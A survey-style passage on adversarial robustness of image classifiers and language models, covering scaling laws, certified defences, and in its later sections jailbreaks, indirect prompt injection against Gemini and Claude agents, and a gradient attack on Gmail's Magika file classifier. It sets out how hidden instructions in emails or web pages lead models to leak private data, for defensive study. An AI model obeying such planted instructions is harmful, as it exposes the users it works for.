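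With the same settings everywhere, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reached 18.6%, compared with 17.2% for the better of the two other methods. The small gain on ImageNet suggests that SORA's main benefit is avoiding collapse.

### What more computing would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss under attack from the size of the network and the amount of data. In its simplest form, for perfect generated images, it is

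L = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E stays the same. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, whereas the usual estimate for language models is 6 × N × D. Most of the difference comes from convolutions, which use every weight at many positions in the image, and some comes from the attack steps.

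With good images, the best use of a larger computing budget is to increase N and D at about the same rate, so ten times the computing means roughly three times as many parameters and three times as many images. A developer who expects to make many predictions can choose a smaller network, since halving its size raises the computing needed to reach the same loss by only about 10%.

The best network in the scaling-law study took more than 10²¹ operations to reach 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. According to the scaling law, accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited computing and perfect training images. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many, for a gain of about 16 points. That much computing would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

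The forecast extrapolates very far from one family of networks on one small dataset, and it assumes the training methods of 2024. Better methods can shift the curve, since MeanSparse gained 1.6 points without further adversarial training. The forecast is therefore good evidence that scaling up the same methods is a poor way to make progress, but weak evidence about the limits of different methods.

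The small human study described in the section on adversarial training also estimated people's accuracy at about 90%, though the agreement with the forecast may be partly luck. On the images that fooled the network, people were right about 64% of the time and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four participants recognised it, or if one recognised it with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the estimate of human accuracy to 96.5%.

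### The value of more data for certified models

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured how the amount of training data affects certified accuracy. They trained Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets to keep total compute constant. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of certified accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 36/255. Increasing compute without adding data helped much less.

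On this trend, raising certified accuracy from 62% to 90% would take five or six doublings, or about 2.4 million images. But the trend has to flatten near the top, as it did on MNIST, and generated images may help less than real ones. The best Lipschitz network cited reached 78.1% with a million extra generated images, while the trend would predict about 84%. Its developers had also filtered those images with a model trained on 940 million others, so the result relied on far more data than the network's own training set.

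The design of Lipschitz networks does not seem to be the main obstacle. Prach and Lampert trained one such design with two settings of the same loss function. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy, while the other gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy.

They suggest instead that robust models cannot use some of the easiest clues in the data. They split the CIFAR-10 images into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The directions after the first 512 account for only 2% of the variation, yet a standard network given only those directions was 85% accurate. A Lipschitz network given the same information certified just 9% of images, because a small change can overwrite such faint signals.

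An artificial task shows how much harder learning can become when a classifier can't rely on an easy clue. Each example has 22 features that are +1 or −1, and a fixed but arbitrary rule assigns a class to every combination. A tiny extra feature reveals the class. A standard classifier can use that feature to make no errors, but an attacker can set it to zero. A robust classifier therefore has to learn the rule for about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Averaged over all possible rules, the robust accuracy of a classifier trained on those examples cannot exceed 50.6%, although a perfect robust classifier exists. This is an extreme case, because the classes of real pictures are much less arbitrary.

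### The cost of each prediction

An adversarially trained network needs no more computation per prediction than a standard network of the same size. Brau and colleagues stress that a Lipschitz network produces its answer and its certificate in a single pass. Developers can usually compute the constrained weights once and store them, but one method recalculates part of each layer for every input, and others need Fourier transforms during the pass. The computation per pass can also differ greatly with network size, since BRONet has 86 million parameters and the largest LipNeXt network has 2 billion.

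Randomized smoothing moves most of the computation from training to use. An answer without a certificate may need 100 passes through the model, while a certificate may need 100,000, which takes 100 seconds at one millisecond per pass. With a diffusion denoiser, every noisy copy also has to go through the diffusion model.

Whether adversarial training or smoothing takes less compute depends on the number of predictions. Suppose standard training makes 100 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures. By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, this takes as much compute as running the model on 15 million pictures, and ten-step adversarial training takes as much as running it on 135 million. Smoothing with 100 copies per prediction makes up the 120 million difference after about 1.2 million predictions. With 100,000 copies, it does so after about 1,200 predictions.

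A network with certified training produces its output in one pass, but proving that the output is stable can take much longer. Interval bounds are quick to compute, while a branch-and-bound verifier may use its full time limit. At the 1,000 seconds per image that Mao and colleagues allowed, checking 10,000 test images one after another could take up to 116 days. Brau and colleagues consider complete verification too slow for real-time use on networks of interesting size. Developers can run complete verification before release to estimate certified accuracy, but users then get no certificate for their own inputs.

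### Losses that averages hide

An average loss of clean accuracy can be spread very unevenly across classes. In a test with ten equally common classes, an average loss of 7.6 points could mean 7.6 points in every class, or 38 points in two classes and none in the other eight. In a dataset with classes of different sizes, such as PathMNIST, a model could fail on a rare class with hardly any effect on the average.

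Certified models carry a similar risk, since strong smoothing noise can stop a model from ever predicting a class, and the leading training methods for smoothing give little weight to hard images. In a medical classifier, the class most affected may be the most important one. Developers can check for this with little extra work, because the tests used to compute the average already include clean, attacked and certified results for every class.

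## How far the levels apply to language models

A language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text, then to follow instructions, and then to refuse harmful ones, a step called safety training. All four levels of robustness exist for these models in some form. Most of the evidence comes from attack experiments, and the few proofs cover either small edits to a text or the actions a surrounding program allows.

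### What changes when the input is text

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can change text only by whole characters or tokens, and so can't follow the gradient in small steps as PGD does.

Researchers also have no agreed budget for what counts as a small change to text. They often use the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. This distance is a poor guide to meaning, because changing "do share the file" to "do not share the file" takes four edits and reverses the instruction, while a paraphrase may take a hundred edits and mean the same. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, see this as a basic limit on adversarial training. A developer can judge whether one rewording still asks for the same thing, but cannot list all the rewordings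 in advance.

The main danger with language models is harmful behaviour rather than a wrong label. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its safety rules. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read while working for someone else. The user's request and the retrieved text arrive in the same prompt, and current models do not reliably tell them apart. Safety training offers little protection against indirect injections, because a hidden instruction to forward an email looks like an ordinary request.

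Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack achieves its goal. It is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. Usefulness is the counterpart of clean accuracy, since a model could resist every jailbreak by refusing every request. Judging whether an attack succeeded is harder than checking for a wrong label. Zaremba and colleagues found that even human evaluators often disagreed about whether an answer to a harmful request broke the rules.

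### Larger models

Size alone does not reliably make a language model robust. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion) into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. They then used a white-box attack to add a few tokens to each text.

On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Model size made no difference on a task of picking the longer of two words.

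Howe and colleagues found that robustness rose steadily with size only when they tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests. These models had gone through safety training, and the researchers suggest that larger models learn more from each safety example. Shi and colleagues, who had tested successive versions of Google's language model Gemini against prompt injection since early 2024, found that its abilities improved dramatically while its robustness did not. Versions that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

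### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers can let them reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training the models against the attacks used. In one task, the model had to solve a sum while a planted text told it to answer 42. In another, it searched a web page that contained misleading instructions. In many such cases, the attack success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time increased. Harmful requests were an exception, because attackers often found wording that made it unclear whether an answer would break the rules.

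Wu, Xiang and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 open models (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, 2025). QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, and about 75% when the limit was 16,000. The prompts had told the models to ignore such instructions, so the extra reasoning helped them apply a clear rule. Another model, Qwen3-8B, refused about 70% of harmful requests however long it reasoned.

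These gains assume that the attacker sees only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself, the share of cases in which a 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning stayed free of the planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. If every token has at least a small chance p of revealing something harmful, the chance that a chain of L tokens does so is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

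With p = 0.0001, that is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked, while a planted command does harm only if the model acts on it. A model that uses tools while it reasons may act on the command before its final answer.

Some work finds that longer reasoning can make models less safe. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that attacks on three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 succeeded least often with reasoning switched off. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that as models reasoned for longer, they became better at their tasks but less safe under altered prompts.

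Two other papers may explain the conflict. *RAPO* (2026) found that models spent a larger share of their reasoning on safety when they refused a jailbreak than when it worked, and that this share shrank as attacks became more complex. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust. Longer reasoning therefore seems to make a model more robust when it has a clear rule and recognises when the rule applies, but it doesn't make up for the lack of a rule.

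### Varied wording

For text, training on altered data means rewriting a prompt in several ways and keeping the same target answer. The rewrites may be paraphrases or contain spelling mistakes or unusual formatting. Web text already includes much of this variety, so ordinary training covers part of this level, as it does for images.

*FLUKE* (2025) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 on reworded maths problems. Its "unrobustness" score is in percent, and lower is better:

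| Change to the problem | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Capital letters | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Active or passive voice | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |

The larger models handled surface changes well, but negation remained hard at every size. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) kept the characters the same but split them into tokens in unusual ways. On multilingual maths problems, this lowered performance by 21% in a model with 4 billion parameters and by 16% in one with 14 billion, although the two performed about equally on normal input.

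As with images, training on random changes gives language models little protection against deliberate ones. Howe and colleagues added random tokens to texts and trained classifiers on the texts that caused errors. This lowered the gradient-based attack's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped larger models less. Shi and colleagues tested a defense applied at the time of use, in which a second model paraphrased retrieved text before Gemini 2.0 processed it, but this stopped few attacks.

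### Adversarial training on text

Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers against the gradient-based attack. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most image experiments.

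This robustness carried over to a weaker attack. When the attacker inserted tokens slightly before the end of the text instead of at the end, only the larger models kept most of their robustness. No model reliably withstood tokens inserted at the beginning. A model that has learned to withstand attacks in one position can therefore remain vulnerable to the same kind of attack in another.

Howe and colleagues then compared the computation needed for attack and defence. When a developer doubled the computation for adversarially training a model of fixed size, the attacker needed more computation to keep the same success rate, but less than twice as much. The attacker therefore gains if both sides double their computation. As models grew, attacks required more computation relative to defence, so the defender might eventually gain the advantage. That forecast extrapolates from fairly small classifiers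 to much larger models, and nobody has tested whether it holds for open-ended conversation.

Scale has helped more clearly with images. Zaremba and colleagues cite AdvXL, a 2024 method used to train a vision model with about a billion parameters on about 5 billion examples. The model reached 71% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255, almost nine points higher than the best model on RobustBench.

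### Attacks on internal representations

Searching for harmful combinations of tokens is slow. Inside the model, however, each token becomes a list of numbers, and developers can change those numbers as smoothly as pixel values. This makes the min-max objective of adversarial training practical again:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(h(x) + δ), y ) ]

Here h is the part of the model up to some layer, g is the rest, and y is the response that the developer wants, such as a refusal. Training repeats these steps:

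1. Run a harmful prompt through the model as far as the chosen layer.
2. Search for the change δ to the numbers at that layer that does most to make the model comply.
3. Update the parameters so that the model refuses in spite of the change.
4. Train on ordinary requests as well, so that the model stays useful.

Shi and colleagues describe two versions of adversarial training from 2024. Xhonneux and colleagues attack the embeddings, the numbers that represent the tokens at the model's input, and report that the resulting robustness can carry over to attacks with real text. Casper and colleagues attack hidden layers, a method called latent adversarial training. They hope to protect against failures nobody has seen yet, since the developer does not need an example of the text that would cause them.

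The budget ε is again an exact number, but it limits changes to the model's internal values, not to the prompt. Most points within the budget match no real text, and a real prompt can shift the values by much more than ε. Even perfect robustness within the budget therefore wouldn't guarantee robustness to any particular set of prompts.

### Training Gemini against hidden instructions

Google DeepMind has published one of the most detailed accounts of adversarial training in a widely used model. Shi and colleagues considered an attacker who plants text in a user's email or documents to make Gemini send private data elsewhere. They ran three automated attacks against an undefended Gemini 2.0. In every setting, at least one attack succeeded in more than 70% of test cases, and an effective attack on the smaller Flash version cost less than $10.

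For Gemini 2.5, they built a training set in three steps:

1. They wrote many realistic conversations with different tools, histories and kinds of private data.
2. They used automated attacks to generate thousands of hidden instructions that worked, and inserted them into the conversations.
3. They generated safe responses by adding a warning to the prompt, and kept those in which the model ignored the hidden instruction and did what the user had asked.

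They then fine-tuned the model on these examples and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour. Some tools appeared only in the test, including the calendar function in the second half of this table. The figures are success rates for stealing a passport number, with attacks designed afresh against each model:

| Task | Automated attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
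| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%, a drop of slightly more than half. The reduction of about 47% that Shi and colleagues report is in percentage points. The training helped most against Beam Search, which produces odd strings of tokens, and least against TAP, which produces natural language.

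An evaluation with old attacks would have greatly overstated the model's robustness. On 1,799 prompts designed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The new attacks in the table used the same three algorithms as the training, so they do not show how well the model resists other kinds of attack.

Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of general ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1,392 on a public leaderboard of chat models, about as high as other top models, which is good evidence that the training left it competitive. To measure any loss exactly, they would have needed to compare it with a Gemini 2.5 that had not received the training. They would have needed the same comparison to separate the training's effect on robustness from the effects of other differences between the two versions.

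Combining defences worked better. A warning in the prompt not to reveal private data lowered TAP's success rate on the calendar task to 10.8% with Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% with Gemini 2.5. However, such a warning can stop users from sharing their own data when they want to, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it works better in their simple test than it would against longer attacks.

### Figures from 2026

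Developers now publish results on prompt injection in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these success rates from the July card for Claude Opus 5, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan:

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
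| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent. Even if those tests were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, and real attackers choose their methods deliberately rather than at random.

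Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can make many attempts. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The lower rate of 63% suggests that some test cases are much harder to attack than others.

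Results also depend on what the model is doing. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, few attacks succeeded directly through chat, but more did through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

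A model can resist hidden instructions better than other models but refuse harmful requests less reliably. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls it the company's most robust model on the Gray Swan benchmark. Yet the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Developers can also improve safety without making a model refuse more. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

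These gains are large, but the cards do not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because successive models differ in many other ways. Like attacked accuracy for images, the figures also measure robustness only to the attacks that were tried.

### Certificates for a limited number of edits

Researchers can prove that a text classifier's answer will survive a certain number of edits. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) states the condition as a positive margin for every text S′ within k edits of the original S:

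score of the right class on S′ − highest other score on S′ > 0

Checking every text soon becomes impractical as the number of allowed edits grows. With a 27-character alphabet, a 100-character sentence has about 5,300 texts one edit away and more than ten million within two edits.

Randomized smoothing has a counterpart for text that deletes tokens instead of adding noise. In *RS-Del* (2023), the smoothed classifier deletes each token with probability q, classifies what remains, and repeats this many times to see which answer is most common. Suppose an attacker changes r tokens. With probability q^r, the random deletion removes all of them, and the classifier sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The attack can therefore lower the share of votes for an answer by at most 1 − q^r. If the answer starts with a share μ and needs more than half, it is safe for up to

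r = ln(1.5 − μ) / ln q

edits, rounded down. For μ = 0.99 and q = 0.9, that is six edits. With q = 0.99 it is 66, but the classifier then has to recognise a text from about 1% of its tokens. As with images, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because it rests on a sample. *CERT-ED* (2024) derives a similar certificate for text that also uses the runner-up's share of the votes.

Erase-and-check protects a filter that detects harmful prompts. If an attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, the developer runs the filter on the full prompt and on 20 shortened versions, each with one more token removed from the end. One of these 21 texts is the original request, so the filter catches the attack whenever it would have caught that request alone.

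If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of checks rises steeply. For a 40-token prompt with up to three insertions, the filter has to check 10,701 versions. False alarms also increase, because a harmless prompt must pass every check. With a 1% false-alarm rate per check and independent errors, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower, since the versions are similar.

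All these certificates cover a classifier's decision, such as "spam" or "harmful", not the text that a chatbot writes. They do not cover paraphrases that exceed the permitted number of edits. Within that number, a certificate can guarantee a mistake, because inserting "not" may change the right answer while the certified answer stays the same. Lipschitz bounds are hard to use instead for a whole language model, because standard attention has no such bound. In 2025, Shi and colleagues wrote that formal worst-case guarantees existed only for small models in toy settings.

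### Limiting what untrusted text can do

A developer can also accept that the model may be fooled and limit the consequences. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, treats the model as an untrusted part of a larger system. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email from Ann:

1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program: find the email, summarise it, show the summary.
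2. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the email and returns a summary.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against a security policy.

A hidden instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox has no effect, because the program has no such step and the email cannot add one. This holds however persuasive the instruction is, so a developer does not have to anticipate the attacker's wording.

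The guarantee covers actions, but the email can still put false statements into the summary and supply data that an action uses. If the user asks the system to send a report to the address in Ann's email, whoever wrote the email chooses the address, and only the security policy can prevent a leak. The guarantee therefore depends on a good policy, and it also requires software without serious bugs. It does not cover jailbreaks, because the design treats the user's request as trusted.

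This design limits flexibility. A request such as "do whatever Ann's email asks" requires the email to determine the actions, which the design forbids. A strict policy may also interrupt the user often for approval. Shi and colleagues recommend combining such designs with adversarial training, so that the system limits the damage when the model is fooled.

### Can any set of guardrails stop every prompt?

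In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), NIST researcher Apostol Vassilev argues that AI security and alignment cannot be made fully robust. The paper adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. NIST (June 2026) presented the result as a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

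Vassilev models guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. His proof goes as follows:

1. Take a forbidden prompt x and the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of up to n bits, so the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of the statement for some x. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such an x, and output it.
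4. That program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For n = 1 billion, that is about 30 bits.
5. For large n, the program is shorter than n bits and outputs x, which contradicts the statement. The checker therefore cannot verify the statement for any prompt.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy does not follow from the proof. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that can describe a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without computing that length. In the proof, the prompt x even comes from the set that the policy blocks. A filter that rejected every prompt would withstand all attacks, although it would be useless. To rule out robust guardrails, a theorem would have to show that no filter can block all harmful prompts and still let harmless ones through.

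Vassilev also proves a version for real systems, which accept prompts of limited length, but this version has the same gap. In one of its two cases, the statement about x is false, so the checker is right not to accept it.

His practical argument is stronger. Language is ambiguous, so the same words can be a historian's question or a request for instructions. Developers also can't test every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 prompts of just 100 tokens. Testing is therefore very unlikely to find every weakness, but this does not prove that every useful system must have one.

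Even if Vassilev's conclusion is right, defenders can still make attacks harder. He points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works. He recommends that developers search for such prompts themselves and keep updating their rules so that old attacks stop working. The Gemini results show that this approach helps but has limits. Attacks designed for the old model mostly failed against the new one, but TAP still succeeded in 94.6% of calendar tests after about 2,200 queries, half as many as it had needed against Gemini 2.0.

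## Robustness in deployed systems, standards and law

Google and Anthropic publish attack results for their language models, but few other organisations disclose the robustness of the models they use. Most evidence about everyday practice comes from surveys and interviews, which reveal more about developers' knowledge and concerns than about how well their models withstand attacks.

### What practitioners report

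For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. They report in the introduction that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, a figure that Chen and Das, among others, repeat. In the detailed results, three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer and 22 of the other 25 organisations said they lacked the tools, but the share is almost nine in ten in both versions.

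When the interviewers asked these organisations which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, and only two chose adversarial examples. Many security analysts assumed that software libraries such as TensorFlow already protected models from attack. A library can supply code for adversarial training, but that code makes a model more robust only if the developer uses it. The sample was small, left out startups, leaned towards security-sensitive fields and came mostly from the United States and Europe.

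Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning. The rest reported data breaches and other ordinary security problems, or gave too little detail to tell. Three of the five cases involved altered inputs. In one, job seekers sent spam to find out what a recruitment system rewarded. The other two were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted they were deliberate.

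That leaves one fairly clear case of deliberate evasion among 139 people. The true number could be higher, since a successful attack may go unnoticed. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and some people declined to take part because they had no experience of the subject. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a smaller interview study, found semi-automated fraud against systems in use. It also found that most participants did not understand the threats well enough to secure their systems.

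In 2023 the same group asked 271 practitioners what an outsider could do with their models. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, found that only 4.1% gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires. Without the need for access to the model, the share rose to 34.6%. They also compared the number of queries that practitioners allowed with the number that published black-box attacks need:

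| Queries an outsider can send | Share of practitioners | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – |
| Under 100 | 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1% | – |
| Unlimited | 16% | – |

The remaining practitioners did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. But in their survey, about 24% of practitioners allow at least 1,000 queries, which is enough for 10 of the 11 attacks. The survey measured access but did not test whether any of the models would fail. Its sample also leaned towards Europe and North America.

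More recent surveys add little about robustness itself. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a university's alumni network and a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. People with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. Neither result is reliable with so few respondents.

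The British government has paid for larger surveys. In early 2024, interviewers for DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report* telephoned 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it, and 47% had no security practices specifically for AI (IFF Research, 2025). The law firm Alston & Bird reports that in the government's 2025/2026 survey of cyber security breaches, 24% of businesses that used, were adopting or were considering AI had such practices. The earlier survey covered only nine sectors, and the two groups of businesses may differ in other ways, so the results do not show that security got worse.

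It is therefore hard to say how much has changed since 2020. These surveys also do not show how many models in use have had adversarial training or have certified guarantees. For example, a business can truthfully report "security practices for AI" if a model's only defense is a restriction on who can log in.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Practitioners may have good reason to worry more about ordinary security weaknesses, such as poor password security, than about gradient-based attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD). *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics to get past machine-learning systems. In a talk on the paper, Apruzzese (2023) said the team had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples.

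The team then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing pages, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's team of in-house attackers, describes what the researchers found in 100 of these pages. The phishers had cropped or masked parts of the page, stretched the imitated company's logo and used other tricks that require knowledge of phishing but no mathematics. Microsoft's team reports that crude methods also fool many vision models.

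The phishing data are good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that optimised attacks are rare. The researchers saw only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence, so they would have missed any page that an attacker had optimised to be classified as harmless with high confidence. The incident database has a similar gap because it contains only failures that somebody noticed and made public.

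In some fields, gradient attacks are also impractical. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers systems that watch network traffic for intruders. Outsiders cannot see the model's gradients or send it test queries, and the features it measures depend on each other, so an attacker can't change them one at a time. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues more broadly that organisations can often manage the risk without a robust model. It reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a collection kept by the research organisation MITRE, and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice.

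If phishers mostly use simple tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching, the usual robustness tests measure the wrong changes. Stretching a logo can alter many pixels by far more than 8/255, a common limit in ℓ∞ tests, so even a phishing detector with excellent certified ℓ∞ robustness could miss the page. Training on cropped, masked and stretched pages would address these tricks more directly, but phishers could then switch to others.

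### An attack on Gmail's malware detection

Google uses a small neural network called Magika in Gmail to identify the type of an attached file, so that the file goes to the right malware scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another file type, the PDF goes to a scanner that isn't designed to detect it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on this step.

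Google had released Magika as open source and used the same parameters in Gmail, so the researchers had white-box access to a production system. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. The attack used gradients to choose which of these bytes to change, and left alone any that the file needed to work. Changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases. With no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always succeeded.

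The researchers also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account. They chose a file that popular antivirus scanners already missed and removed its ".pdf" extension, because Gmail appears to send files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. The demonstration shows that an adversarial example can defeat one part of a real security system, but the attacker still had to get past the other parts by different means.

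In tests of defences for Magika, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 99% to 97% when it covered changes of up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it covered 15 bytes. A fall from 99% to 97% means 20,000 more misidentified files per million. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had allowed for still succeeded almost every time, which is a serious weakness because nothing forces a malware author to keep changes small.

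Nasr and colleagues then developed their own defence, which Google has deployed in Gmail. An attacker with ample resources needs to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time. This holds for attackers who cannot see the deployed model, a weaker standard than the white-box one that Carlini and colleagues recommend for research. Nasr and colleagues aimed to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system.

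The attack was an authorised test, and according to the paper, very few real attackers are known to have used gradients to cause harm. The test shows that production systems can be attacked this way, and that such cases are rare because of attackers' incentives. Attackers use the easiest method that works. If defenders block the simple tricks, optimised attacks become relatively more attractive, particularly where a company has published its model.

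### Proofs for aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation regulators expect strong evidence before a system flies, and researchers have tried to prove systems robust instead of waiting for attacks to expose flaws. Their standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. It tells an aircraft whether to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or reports "clear of conflict". The original design uses lookup tables of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for some aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the tables in less than 3 megabytes.

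Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each, and about 13,000 parameters. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete and checked ten properties of these networks with a verifier called Reluplex. One property was that a network must never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied.

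Other properties failed, including one that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples on most of the networks it checked. It also ran out of time on some problems, even though the networks were tiny.

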